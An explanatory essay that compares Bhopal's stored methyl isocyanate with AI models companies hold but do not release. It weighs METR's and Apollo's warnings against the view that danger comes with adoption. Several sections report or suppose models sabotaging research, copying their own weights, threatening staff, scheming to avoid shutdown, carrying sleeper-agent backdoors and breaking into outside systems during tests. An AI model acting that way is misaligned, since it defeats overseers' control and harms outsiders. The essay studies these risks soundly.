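# Hazardous chemical intermediates and unreleased AI models

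## Methyl isocyanate, chemical intermediates and unreleased AI models

Methyl isocyanate, or MIC, is a volatile and highly toxic liquid that chemical companies used to make insecticides. On the night of 2 December 1984, tons of it escaped from a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, and killed thousands of people who lived nearby. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It kept MIC on site to make carbaryl, an insecticide sold under the brand name Sevin. MIC was therefore an intermediate, a substance that a plant makes in one step of a process and uses up in a later step.

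Companies that develop AI also hold models that the public cannot buy. A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and it never releases some of the models it trains. The comparison with methyl isocyanate (MIC) raises the question of whether such models are a similar kind of hazard, one that can hurt outsiders and can grow whether or not consumers adopt AI. Adoption here means the spread of a technology's actual use among people and organisations. Safety engineers use "hazard" for a capacity to do harm and "risk" for a measure that also includes how likely the harm is, so a full tank of MIC is a hazard even when nothing goes wrong.

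### From phosgene to carbaryl

The Bhopal plant made MIC in two reactions. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of the investigation that Union Carbide published in March of that year, sets them out. Workers made phosgene, a poisonous gas, on the site from carbon monoxide and chlorine. They mixed it as a vapour with methylamine, which came in by truck, and the two gave methylcarbamoyl chloride and hydrogen chloride. Heat then split the methylcarbamoyl chloride into MIC and more hydrogen chloride. In a separate unit the MIC met 1-naphthol and became carbaryl. In symbols:

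COCl₂ + CH₃NH₂ → CH₃NHCOCl + HCl

CH₃NHCOCl → CH₃NCO + HCl

CH₃NCO + C₁₀H₇OH → CH₃NHCOOC₁₀H₇

MIC (CH₃NCO) is a product on the second line and a reactant on the third. In the last reaction, the whole molecule adds to the naphthol with no by-product, so if all goes well the carbaryl contains no free MIC. Methylcarbamoyl chloride is also an intermediate, but at Bhopal it passed straight from one vessel to the next, while MIC was stored in three 57-cubic-metre tanks under a mound of earth and a concrete deck. Two tanks held stock for the carbaryl unit, and the third was for emergencies and for batches that failed the purity test.

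The fullest explanation of why plants stored methyl isocyanate (MIC) comes from Union Carbide's older plant at Institute, West Virginia, which had a similar design. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of that plant under its last owner, attributes the storage to mismatched production schedules. The MIC unit ran best without a break for most of the year. Two of the pesticides made at Institute used MIC all year round, but a third, carbaryl, needed it for only four or five months. Even then, the carbaryl reactor ran for twelve days and stopped for three so that workers could dissolve the solids that had built up inside. The plant's MIC consumption swung between 5,000 and 100,000 pounds a day, while operators could vary the MIC unit's output only by a factor of about three. Stored MIC absorbed the difference. Engineers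 call the amount on a site at one time the inventory.

Trevor Kletz, an engineer who spent much of his career on chemical accidents, wrote in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009) that storing MIC was "convenient but nonessential", because the plant could have used it as fast as it made it. Chemical engineers had a slogan for this, "What you don't have can't leak". They call the practice inherently safer design, which means removing or shrinking a hazard in the design of a process before adding equipment and procedures to control it.

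Methyl isocyanate (MIC) is unusually dangerous to store. It boils at 39°C, not far above the temperature of a hot day, and the National Research Council gives its vapour pressure at 20°C as 54 kilopascals, about half of atmospheric pressure, so a spill turns to gas quickly. The gas is heavier than air and stays near the ground, where people breathe it. MIC also reacts with water, producing methylamine, carbon dioxide and heat. Heat makes MIC molecules link together into a solid, and this reaction releases more heat. In a closed tank, the heat from each reaction speeds up both, and the pressure climbs. Operators therefore keep the liquid between −10°C and 0°C and keep water away from it.

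Very little MIC is needed to hurt someone. Emergency planners in the valley where Institute lies used a limit of five parts of MIC per million parts of air, the most that nearly anyone could breathe for an hour without life-threatening effects. Carbaryl is far less toxic. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts it in the lowest of four toxicity classes when inhaled and the second-highest when swallowed. A buyer could not have learned from the label on a packet of Sevin about MIC, the most dangerous substance in the factory.

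### The accident and the dead

The MIC unit had been shut since 23 October 1984 when the accident happened, but tank 610 still held 41 tonnes of MIC, which a badly run distillation had contaminated with chloroform. Staff had disconnected the temperature alarm and, in June, turned off the refrigeration, which left the liquid at 15°C to 20°C. The scrubber that should have neutralised escaping gas was on standby, and the flare that should have burned it was down for maintenance. Between 450 and 900 kilograms of water then got into the tank. Union Carbide's investigators suggested that it came either through a nitrogen line, by mistake or on purpose, or from the washing of nearby pipes; Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, point instead to the flushing of a clogged vent valve on the tank itself. The contents heated to more than 200°C. Shortly after midnight a safety valve opened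 and stayed open for about two hours. The National Research Council estimates that over 40 tons of MIC escaped. Many residents woke, ran outside and were exposed to the gas in the street.

That tonnage is probably too high. It is close to everything the tank held, but Union Carbide's investigators later found residue in the tank that was about half MIC trimer, the solid that forms when MIC reacts with itself, so some of the MIC never escaped. Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) puts the release at about 27 tonnes of MIC along with other chemicals.

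The number of deaths is much less certain than the tonnage. The National Research Council reports that close to 3,800 people were killed immediately. The official Indian count is 5,295, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. Survivors' organisations object that this count leaves out everyone who died after 1997. According to The Week (2022), they cite an Indian Council of Medical Research epidemiological report with 9,667 deaths up to 1994, a 2017 modelling paper with 8,489 deaths between 1984 and 1993, and a projection of 23,000 deaths by 2009. Amnesty International puts the toll at up to 10,000 within three days and more than 22,000 in all.

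Much, but not all, of the difference between the estimates comes from the periods they cover. Amnesty International's upper figure for three days is larger than the medical council's figure for ten years, so they cannot both be right. A toll of 8,000 to 10,000 for the first decade looks best supported, because an epidemiological study and a statistical model separately produced figures in that range. The totals above 20,000 rely on projection. The gas killed people because they lived near the plant, whether or not they had ever bought Sevin.

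### MIC as a traded good

Other manufacturers bought MIC, though consumers never did. Union Carbide began to produce it at Institute in the 1960s, and the National Research Council records that at first all of the plant's output went to other facilities or other companies. Institute did not start using its own MIC until 1976, when it began making a pesticide called aldicarb. Carbaryl followed in 1978. By then the plant was shipping MIC to customers in France, India, Brazil and the United States, including FMC and DuPont, the American companies that both made pesticides from it. Union Carbide built the MIC unit at Bhopal in the late 1970s to meet demand abroad, and started it up in 1980.

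Kletz described MIC as neither a raw material nor a product. That fits Bhopal, where MIC went from the tanks to the carbaryl unit next door, but at Institute it was a product sold to customers. After the Bhopal accident, Union Carbide cut back its shipments, and DuPont developed a way to make MIC and use it almost immediately, without storing it in a tank.

Because firms did buy MIC, a comparison with AI has to rest on the narrower claim that the general public did not buy it and that the people who died had no part in these sales. This trade between firms also has a counterpart in AI, since a company can offer a model only to a few selected partners.

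### What AI companies hold

The AI models discussed here are programs that have learned to write, reason and operate computers from very large amounts of text and other data. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, which CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a paper from a European think tank, describes as the fundamental numerical parameters that define how a model behaves. The weights are a very long list of numbers in a file, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. Training adjusts the numbers gradually, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A late checkpoint may be able to do nearly everything the finished model can.

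Release means making a model available outside the company. It can be general, when anyone may sign up, or limited, when only selected partners get access. Internal deployment means making a model available for use only within the company, a definition that comes from Charlotte Stix and colleagues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and is now the usual one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds the condition that the system must be doing real work inside the company, not merely be under construction. Many unreleased models, such as a checkpoint that engineers are only testing, do not meet this condition and so are not internally deployed. The distinction matters because a model can do harm during a test as well as during office work.

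Developers build some safeguards into a model by training it to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards surround the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, monitoring of what it does, and isolation from the internet. Customers normally use a model with its safeguards on, but staff may not. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* reports that leading companies often use "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request, for research and development. Staff may also be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools, while customers get a fixed interface that records and limits use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that unless a company can discover what a new model can do before staff start to use it, the existing safeguards may not fit the model, and the company will tend to find the gaps only after something has failed.

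Unreleased models come in three kinds, and companies have documented each of them.

The most familiar kind of unreleased model is an early version of a coming product. Late in training, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let its staff provisionally use several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, and more staff adopted them over time. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary since revised, cites Anthropic's own documentation for this. It also gives the older example of GPT-4, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had available internally for six months before its public release. Such models are unreleased only temporarily, so in chemical terms they are closer to a finished product in a warehouse than to an intermediate.

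A company may also keep a model as a tool for its own work or for making other models. The helpful-only versions are one example. Pistillo also quotes Anthropic as saying that it uses existing Claude models to help develop future generations of Claude. This example fits only partly, since some of those models are presumably on sale already. The statement is therefore better evidence that Anthropic uses models this way than that it keeps them secret. Models kept as tools are the kind that most resembles MIC, because their purpose is to help make something else. Their work can range from small, self-contained jobs to long stretches of research with little human oversight, and they may never be released.

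The remaining kind is the research model that nobody plans to release in any form. OpenAI trained one in the spring of 2026 and later called it Internal Model 1. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's flagship models. The same document describes it as the main driver of an incident that July in which models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In an update during the investigation, OpenAI (2026) called it a research prototype "never intended for public release".

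The boundaries between these kinds are loose. The Opus 4.6 snapshots were both a future product and an internal tool, and a company can decide at a late stage to release a research model or shelve a product. Plans can change quickly, and when they do, the model's purpose changes but its capabilities stay the same because they depend on its weights.

### What the comparison claims

Put to work on AI, the story of MIC yields three separate claims, and each can be true or false without the others.

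The plainest similarity is that outsiders can be harmed by something that has not been offered to the public. At Bhopal, people were killed by MIC that escaped from a tank supplying the next unit of the plant, without any of it being sold to the public. For AI, the claim is that a model can reach people or computers outside the company even though the company has offered it to nobody. This might happen through the model's own actions, theft of its weights, or misuse by staff.

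A bolder claim is that the hazard depends on what a company holds, not on what it sells. MIC production had been stopped for almost six weeks, but the 41 tonnes still in Tank 610 determined how much could be released. The *Loss Prevention Bulletin* summary faults the plant for letting its safety equipment lapse "without recognising that a hazard remained" once production had stopped. By 22 December the plant had turned all its remaining MIC into carbaryl, which removed the hazard from the stock. Applied to AI, the claim is that a model's capacity for harm depends on its weights and on what the company connects it to, not on its number of subscribers. Expected sales can still affect what a company holds. Union Carbide kept MIC because it expected to sell pesticide, and an AI company may likewise need customers, or investors who expect customers, to pay for the next model.

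The comparison also holds that outsiders cannot see the hazard, which was only partly true at Bhopal. The plant's neighbours did not know the danger. A confidential Union Carbide report of 1974 had described MIC as a "poison to humans" if inhaled, and Amnesty International accuses the company of withholding what it knew about the toxicology even while doctors were treating the injured. The authorities knew more than the residents did. The Indian government had licensed the plant in 1975 to make and store MIC, and local officials were aware of some of the safety problems but reluctant to press a large employer. American legislators later wrote a public right to such information into US law. With an unreleased AI model, the state may know as little as the public does. The model has no visible tank or smell, and for six months the public could not try GPT-4.

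## The view that unreleased models already endanger the public

The argument that unreleased models already endanger the public owes much to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short essay METR published in January 2025. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It wrote that companies and outside testers were putting most of their effort into checking models before public release, and it counted its own past work as part of this problem.

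METR argues that a company can expose people who have no dealings with it to large risks merely by possessing a powerful model or using it in-house. Testing before release suits cars, children's toys and medicines, where the person most likely to be hurt is the buyer. It would also suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. METR calls such tests probably necessary but insufficient.

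METR describes three ways an unreleased model could harm outsiders: theft of the weights, misuse by staff, and the model pursuing goals nobody gave it. Later writers place more emphasis on a fourth, in which models speed up the development of stronger models. Of the four, only theft can happen while the model isn't running.

### Theft of the weights

A thief could copy the model's weights, or learn the methods behind it and train an equivalent, and then use the result to do harm. The company doesn't need to be running the model, because the thief would run it. Tests before release help little, because the thief's version lacks the filters and monitoring that the company applies to the model its customers use.

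METR's most distinctive point, made in a footnote, is that even storing a powerful enough model could be an unacceptable security threat. If a company withdraws a model from the public, customers can no longer misuse it, and if staff stop using it, the risks of internal use end too. But once the weights exist, whoever holds them risks having them stolen, even if nobody trains or runs anything again. Similarly, the MIC in tank 610 remained after the unit that made it had shut down.

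Unreleased models may also be the ones most worth stealing. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, points out that a country which steals only released models will always be some months behind. To catch up, it has to steal internal models as soon as they are trained. By 2025, training a leading model cost close to a billion dollars and required chips that American export controls were meant to keep from rivals, so stealing a model could look cheaper than building one. If the stolen model could do AI research itself, the essay argues, China's energy supply and readiness to build might reverse the American lead.

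In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights from theft. Level 1 keeps out hobbyists, level 3 should keep out criminal gangs without state backing, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attackers who work for governments. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both sit at or just below level 3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

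Anthropic disputes the rating but concedes that a capable government could probably get past its safeguards. Faisal also notes that the company's August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no leading developer meets the bar of defending against them. Anthropic had already excluded all sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was adopting in May 2025, by amending a footnote in its safety policy. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.

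*The Hidden AI Frontier* gives reasons to expect the gap to last. Networks cut off from the internet slow research and deter recruits. Fixing widely used open-source software helps competitors as much as the firm that pays for the fixes. Good security takes so long to build that a company that waits for its first serious breach may start too late.

Successful thefts are another matter. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented an intruder taking the weights of an unreleased model from one of the leading companies. There have been several lesser breaches:

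- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports both cases. Access of this kind lets an outsider use a model but does not hand over the weights.
- In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts, as Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, recounts.
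- In October 2026 intruders twice reached the systems of Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts.

The Fireworks case comes closest to supporting this view. In *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026) interprets "incomplete models" as partly trained weights. That is the natural reading, but access to a file does not prove that anyone kept a copy. The weights belonged to customers, not a leading developer, and the thieves may not have cared much about them. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a financially motivated gang, and Fireworks linked the breaches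 to a wider trade in which criminals hijack companies' paid access to models and resell it.

When Fireworks first disclosed the breach, it said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models, and it took about a month to correct this, as 林 notes. A better-hidden theft by a state might take far longer to surface, if it surfaced at all, which is a reason to be cautious about the clean record elsewhere.

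A model can also be copied more cheaply by distillation, in which a firm collects the model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Townsend (2026) describes the method in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Three American security agencies warned about it in September 2026, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that they accused six China-based firms of using it on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The copier doesn't need the model's weights but does need a running model that answers questions, so distillation works best on models that anyone can sign up for. Keeping a model internal protects against distillation, which counts against the view that release makes little difference.

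### Misuse from inside

An employee might use a powerful model for private or political ends. METR also worries more generally that society probably does not want a few people deciding in secret how to use such systems. Such uses require a running model, and a test before release comes too late if staff have already been using it for months.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, treats this route as outside its scope but outlines it in a footnote. A rogue employee could misuse the model directly, or could tamper with the training of the next one to give it a hidden loyalty that later generations inherit.

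A mild version of insider misuse has already happened. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered only after an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and used them outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this access remained open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that would have blocked dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any model weights.

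That article's headline concerns a separate lapse on the same contractor platforms. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, the filters were missing for eleven months without Anthropic noticing.

### Goals nobody gave the model

The remaining route to harm in METR's essay needs no human wrongdoer. A model working inside a company might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside machines, or persuade or threaten people into helping it. It can do this only while it is running, but it runs during training and testing, so a company cannot wait until the model is finished before taking precautions.

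*AI Behind Closed Doors* gives two main explanations for why a model might do such things. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, or a model may learn to behave well in training and then meet situations that training never covered. The paper adds a more contested hypothesis, that almost any long and difficult project goes better with more resources and no interruptions. A model might therefore try to gather computing power and avoid being switched off, whatever its task and even without malice. Researchers call this scheming if the model also hides what it is doing, and the better a model is at scheming, the less their tests will show.

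An outsider can cause similar trouble on purpose. *The Hidden AI Frontier* cites 2024 research on "sleeper agents", models that pass every safety test and misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. It also cites a 2023 study in which about 100 doctored training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. Unreleased models are a convenient target because engineers are still changing them.

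When METR and Apollo wrote, the evidence for this route came from laboratory set-ups. By August 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had reported in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that models under test had broken into other companies' systems (*AISN #78*, "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic").

### Models that build stronger models

Companies already use AI to write code, prepare training data and run experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes how this could lead to a cycle in which each model helps build a better one, which then takes over as the researcher, and human researchers do less of the work each time. This requires running the models a great deal. Faster research causes harm only indirectly, by making the internal model more valuable to thieves and by letting a flaw or a planted loyalty pass from one generation to the next. Each round also produces more capable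 weights that have to be guarded.

The paper builds its two main scenarios on this loop. In the first, developers or governments lose control, either because progress runs too fast for governments to prepare or because a scheming model with a part in the research gathers computing power and permissions until its developers can no longer stop it. In the second, a company with millions of AI researchers could pull far ahead of everyone else without outsiders noticing. Apollo's own summary of the paper includes the possibility that a small group uses such a lead to stage a coup.

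Both scenarios depend on what the company gives the model access to. A model that does research needs computing power, the company's code and the internet, and it may also be able to change its own training or the systems that oversee it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* expects safeguards to be weaker inside the company than outside, because they often make a model less capable, which gives staff a motive to do without them. Concern for its reputation with customers also encourages a company to be cautious before release, but this concern is weaker while the model has no customers. The paper calls this part of its account speculative because outsiders could see so little of what companies did.

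### Why companies might release less

*AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that companies will hold back their best models rather than release them within weeks. If they always released them that quickly, most of these worries would be limited to a short period before each launch. An advanced model could be most valuable to an AI company by doing the work of its own researchers, who are scarce and expensive, and selling the model would give competitors the same help. If the first company to reach human-level AI expects to take most of the market, it has even less reason to show what it has, and subscription income might come to look small by comparison.

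The paper's evidence is thin, as its authors acknowledge. Besides the six months GPT-4 went unreleased, it cites OpenAI's Voice Engine, which was ready in late 2022 and became public in early 2024, and an Anthropic employee's remark that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. It also mentions Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A few delays from 2022 and 2023 are not enough to establish a trend, and OpenAI held back Voice Engine partly out of caution.

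Later evidence is mixed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, a clear case of a company holding a better model than it sells. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a later work by Delaney, who co-wrote *The Hidden AI Frontier*, describes companies running their most capable models internally for weeks before release, while the earlier essay said months. The prediction that companies would keep their best models internal permanently looks unproven so far. A gap of weeks still leaves time for theft or an accident, but much less time for a company to pull ahead unnoticed.

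### Pathogens, reactors and pesticides

People who hold this view often compare AI with other dangerous technologies that require precautions before they are sold. METR cites pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strong security measures long before deployment. *The Hidden AI Frontier* notes that a laboratory handling dangerous pathogens is not exempt from safety rules just because it has no product to sell. It also warns that an AI accident could do to the industry what Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* draws the widest range of comparisons, covering chemicals, biology, reactors, aircraft, drugs and medical devices. It gives most attention to biological agents and toxins, new chemical substances and new pesticides.

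None of the three bases its argument on chemical intermediates. Apollo's pesticides come closest to Bhopal, but a new pesticide corresponds to carbaryl, the final product, rather than to MIC, the intermediate. Pathogens are a reasonable comparison for theft, because a thief needs only a small sample to grow more, and a stolen file of weights can similarly be copied. But the comparison omits the use of one dangerous thing to make the next, which worries Apollo most and which an intermediate would illustrate.

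### From "could" to "is likely to"

METR wrote mostly about what models can, may or could do. That establishes a hazard but not the size of the risk, and neither METR's essay nor *The Hidden AI Frontier* estimates the probability of harm.

Anthropic has at least rated the risks in words. According to rud.is's summary of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models now score too well on its best tests for the results to show the models' limits. Anthropic has an obvious interest in low ratings, so the increase is more informative than the ratings themselves.

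For a theft to harm the public, attackers must break in, which looks like the easy part, then get the file out unnoticed, find enough chips to run it, and use it in a way that injures someone. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that selling access to a stolen model would pay, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI. He allows a possible exception for models the public could not already get, which includes unreleased ones. A government that wanted the model for hacking or weapons research would not care about profit. Given what such a model is worth and how the companies describe their own defences, an attempt by a state within the next few years seems more likely than not, but it is much harder to say whether bystanders would then be harmed.

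The evidence for the other routes is uneven. The contractors' case makes weeks of unauthorised use seem realistic, but nothing in it suggests that anyone tried to build a weapon. Models have now broken into real computer systems, as METR warned they could. Yet in the cases that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes, the company or its testers had turned off the cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a model that goes too far in a hacking test is quite different from one that schemes for months. Apollo's loss-of-control scenario requires a model with hidden aims, broad permissions, and overseers who miss what it is doing, all at once. The coup also requires willing people. Nobody has shown that any of these scenarios is likely to play out in full.

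How likely the harm must be depends on what the argument is used to justify. METR asked companies to test models before staff use them widely, secure the weights before training anything stronger, publish their policies and protect whistleblowers. Those steps are worth taking even if the chance of disaster is small, and part of the reasoning behind them is now fairly common. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defined catastrophic risk as something that can arise from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", a definition it described as consistent with existing state law. Harjas makes a much larger demand, that America stop its companies from pushing the frontier until they can keep out state hackers. To justify that, the harm would have to be likely, or someone would at least have to estimate how likely it is.

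## The view that danger comes with adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think the danger from AI comes mainly from how people and organisations use it. Their long essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes this case and disputes the idea that AI will soon become superintelligent and escape human control. They use "normal" to describe even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades and with people still in charge.

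Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to correct misreadings. It restates the thesis in a sentence: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." They think a long chain of causes separates a more capable model from any effect on society. They worry less about how fast capabilities grow because people can intervene at many points along that chain. METR's warning that a company can endanger strangers merely by possessing a powerful model seems to contradict this view directly.

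### From invention to everyday use

The essay divides the chain into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption, in the essay's narrow sense, is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion covers the changes in habits, organisations, laws and norms that must follow before the product makes much difference.

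Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software: large language models come first, then an AI code editor, then individuals who create simple apps with AI, and finally "extreme personalization". The gaps between stages can be wide. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is weak evidence that AI can practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge and legal practice depends on skills that are much harder to test.

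Later stages also feed back into earlier ones. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis by Steve Newman that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, illustrates this by comparing AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human after three hours of training. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they have to practise on real roads, and they took more than two decades to develop. Newman expects most valuable work to resemble driving, because much of what a model would need to know is a trade secret, has never been written down, or can be learned only by experimenting on people, which societies will be slow to allow.

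People don't always use a capability they have access to. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to the guide. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. The low figure supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the jump suggests that a product change can remove some barriers very quickly.

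### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are genetically almost identical to their distant ancestors but have vastly more power, which comes from tools and from other people. Patel (2026) similarly argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence were simply the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.

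A more capable model becomes more powerful only if somebody gives it money, permissions or a connection to important machines. The guide argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

Safety work should therefore concentrate on what a system can reach. *Lab vs. Life* favours tests before deployment, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it leaves set limits, mathematical proofs about how it will behave, and simpler, more trusted AI programs to watch over it. Each system should also have only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor put less faith in training models to refuse harmful requests. They consider such training easy to defeat, partly because a model rarely has information about who is asking or why, so the main defences have to be in the places that attackers would target.

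They also expect companies to want control for commercial reasons, predicting that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". This is plausible when the errors harm the company or its customers, but less convincing when they harm other people, because the company may never pay for the damage.

### Why high-stakes uses should spread slowly

The essay predicts that AI will spread most slowly in areas where mistakes can kill or ruin people. Modern models are complex and hard to interpret, so testers cannot foresee every situation the models will meet. The essay's example is a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital software, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

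Experiences like this make buyers cautious, and regulators, courts and insurers add to that caution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most software developers took up coding assistants within one to four years of release, but medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research often needs three to five more years for approval, training and integration into clinics. The report notes that experts disagree about whether these delays will last.

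Slow adoption helps because faults show up while few people depend on the system. If a tool reaches ten hospitals before it reaches a thousand, doctors can report its errors, the maker can correct them, and a regulator can stop sales if the maker doesn't. Institutions can apply what they learn from each round of use to the next. But this means some faults are found only after a tool has reached patients, as happened with the sepsis tool.

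Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear power a better precedent than nuclear weapons for accidents with otherwise harmless AI. People near the plants felt the danger, and public opposition severely held back the industry in many countries. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not to build reactors. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor saw the United States and China racing to develop models in 2025, but no matching rush to adopt them carelessly.

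This view depends on new AI systems meeting the same obstacles as older technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the opposing view, that sufficiently capable systems would adapt to each workplace, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own deployment. On that view, the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. So far the evidence suggests that adoption is slow in medicine but fast in software, which is the industry AI companies work in.

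### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since founded a non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes the group's outlook with a chart. One axis measures how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the obstacles between capabilities and effects. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow the technology because they too expect it to overcome the obstacles. People who defend existing professions and rules as they are score low on the first and high on the second. STABL aims to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

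The group expects AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expects society to transform only as fast as people and organisations change. It gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. The useful question is how to make trials faster without making them unsafe.

The larger shift concerns AI that automates AI research. In September 2025 the guide described the field as nowhere close to this. A footnote said that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did learn to improve itself. By November 2026 measuring progress towards self-improving AI had become the first item on STABL's research agenda. The group doubts most forecasts of an explosion in capabilities because they rest on tasks with easily checked results, where AI has advanced fastest. It sees "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended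 ones. In its first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

That is useful evidence about complete research projects, but a company can gain a great deal from AI without handing over a whole project. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, and the results are often easy to check. A model that can't do research independently could still speed up the scientists who use it.

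Kapoor and colleagues want safety to rest on many layers of defence, and making models behave well is only one of them. They call resilience "the most neglected component today". Resilience here means society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause.

### What follows for unreleased models

On this view, an unreleased model should be less dangerous than the same model in wide use. No hospital, bank or power company relies on it, so its errors cannot spread through them, and no outside criminal can ask it for help. It can hurt someone outside the company only through the developer's own systems or through a person willing to take its output outside, whereas MIC could spread beyond the plant on its own once the valve on tank 610 had opened.

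The developer also counts as an adopter, because the essay's definition of adoption includes firms. Its staff have to decide which jobs to give the model, learn where it fails and change how they work. They can keep the model off the internet, give it read-only access to most files, and require a person's approval before it changes anything important. The developer has the same kinds of control as a cautious hospital, and can also retrain the model or switch it off.

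Even theft partly fits the framework, since stolen weights do nothing until the thief runs them. But the reasons for slow adoption mostly don't apply to thieves. A military hacking unit does not need a regulator's approval, and it has no customers who might sue. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about people who use AI for terrorism or cyberwarfare, and they propose resilience, such as software that is harder to break into. Better-defended networks would help against a stolen model, a model that escaped during a test, and an ordinary criminal.

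Resilience is harder to build against a model that defenders have never seen. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If that happens, hospitals and software firms can use a public model to find the weaknesses that an internal one might exploit a few weeks later. If companies began to keep much stronger models to themselves, outsiders would have to prepare without knowing what those models could do. The essay recommends wider access to powerful AI to prevent a concentration of power, so it gives little support to a company that withholds its best model indefinitely.

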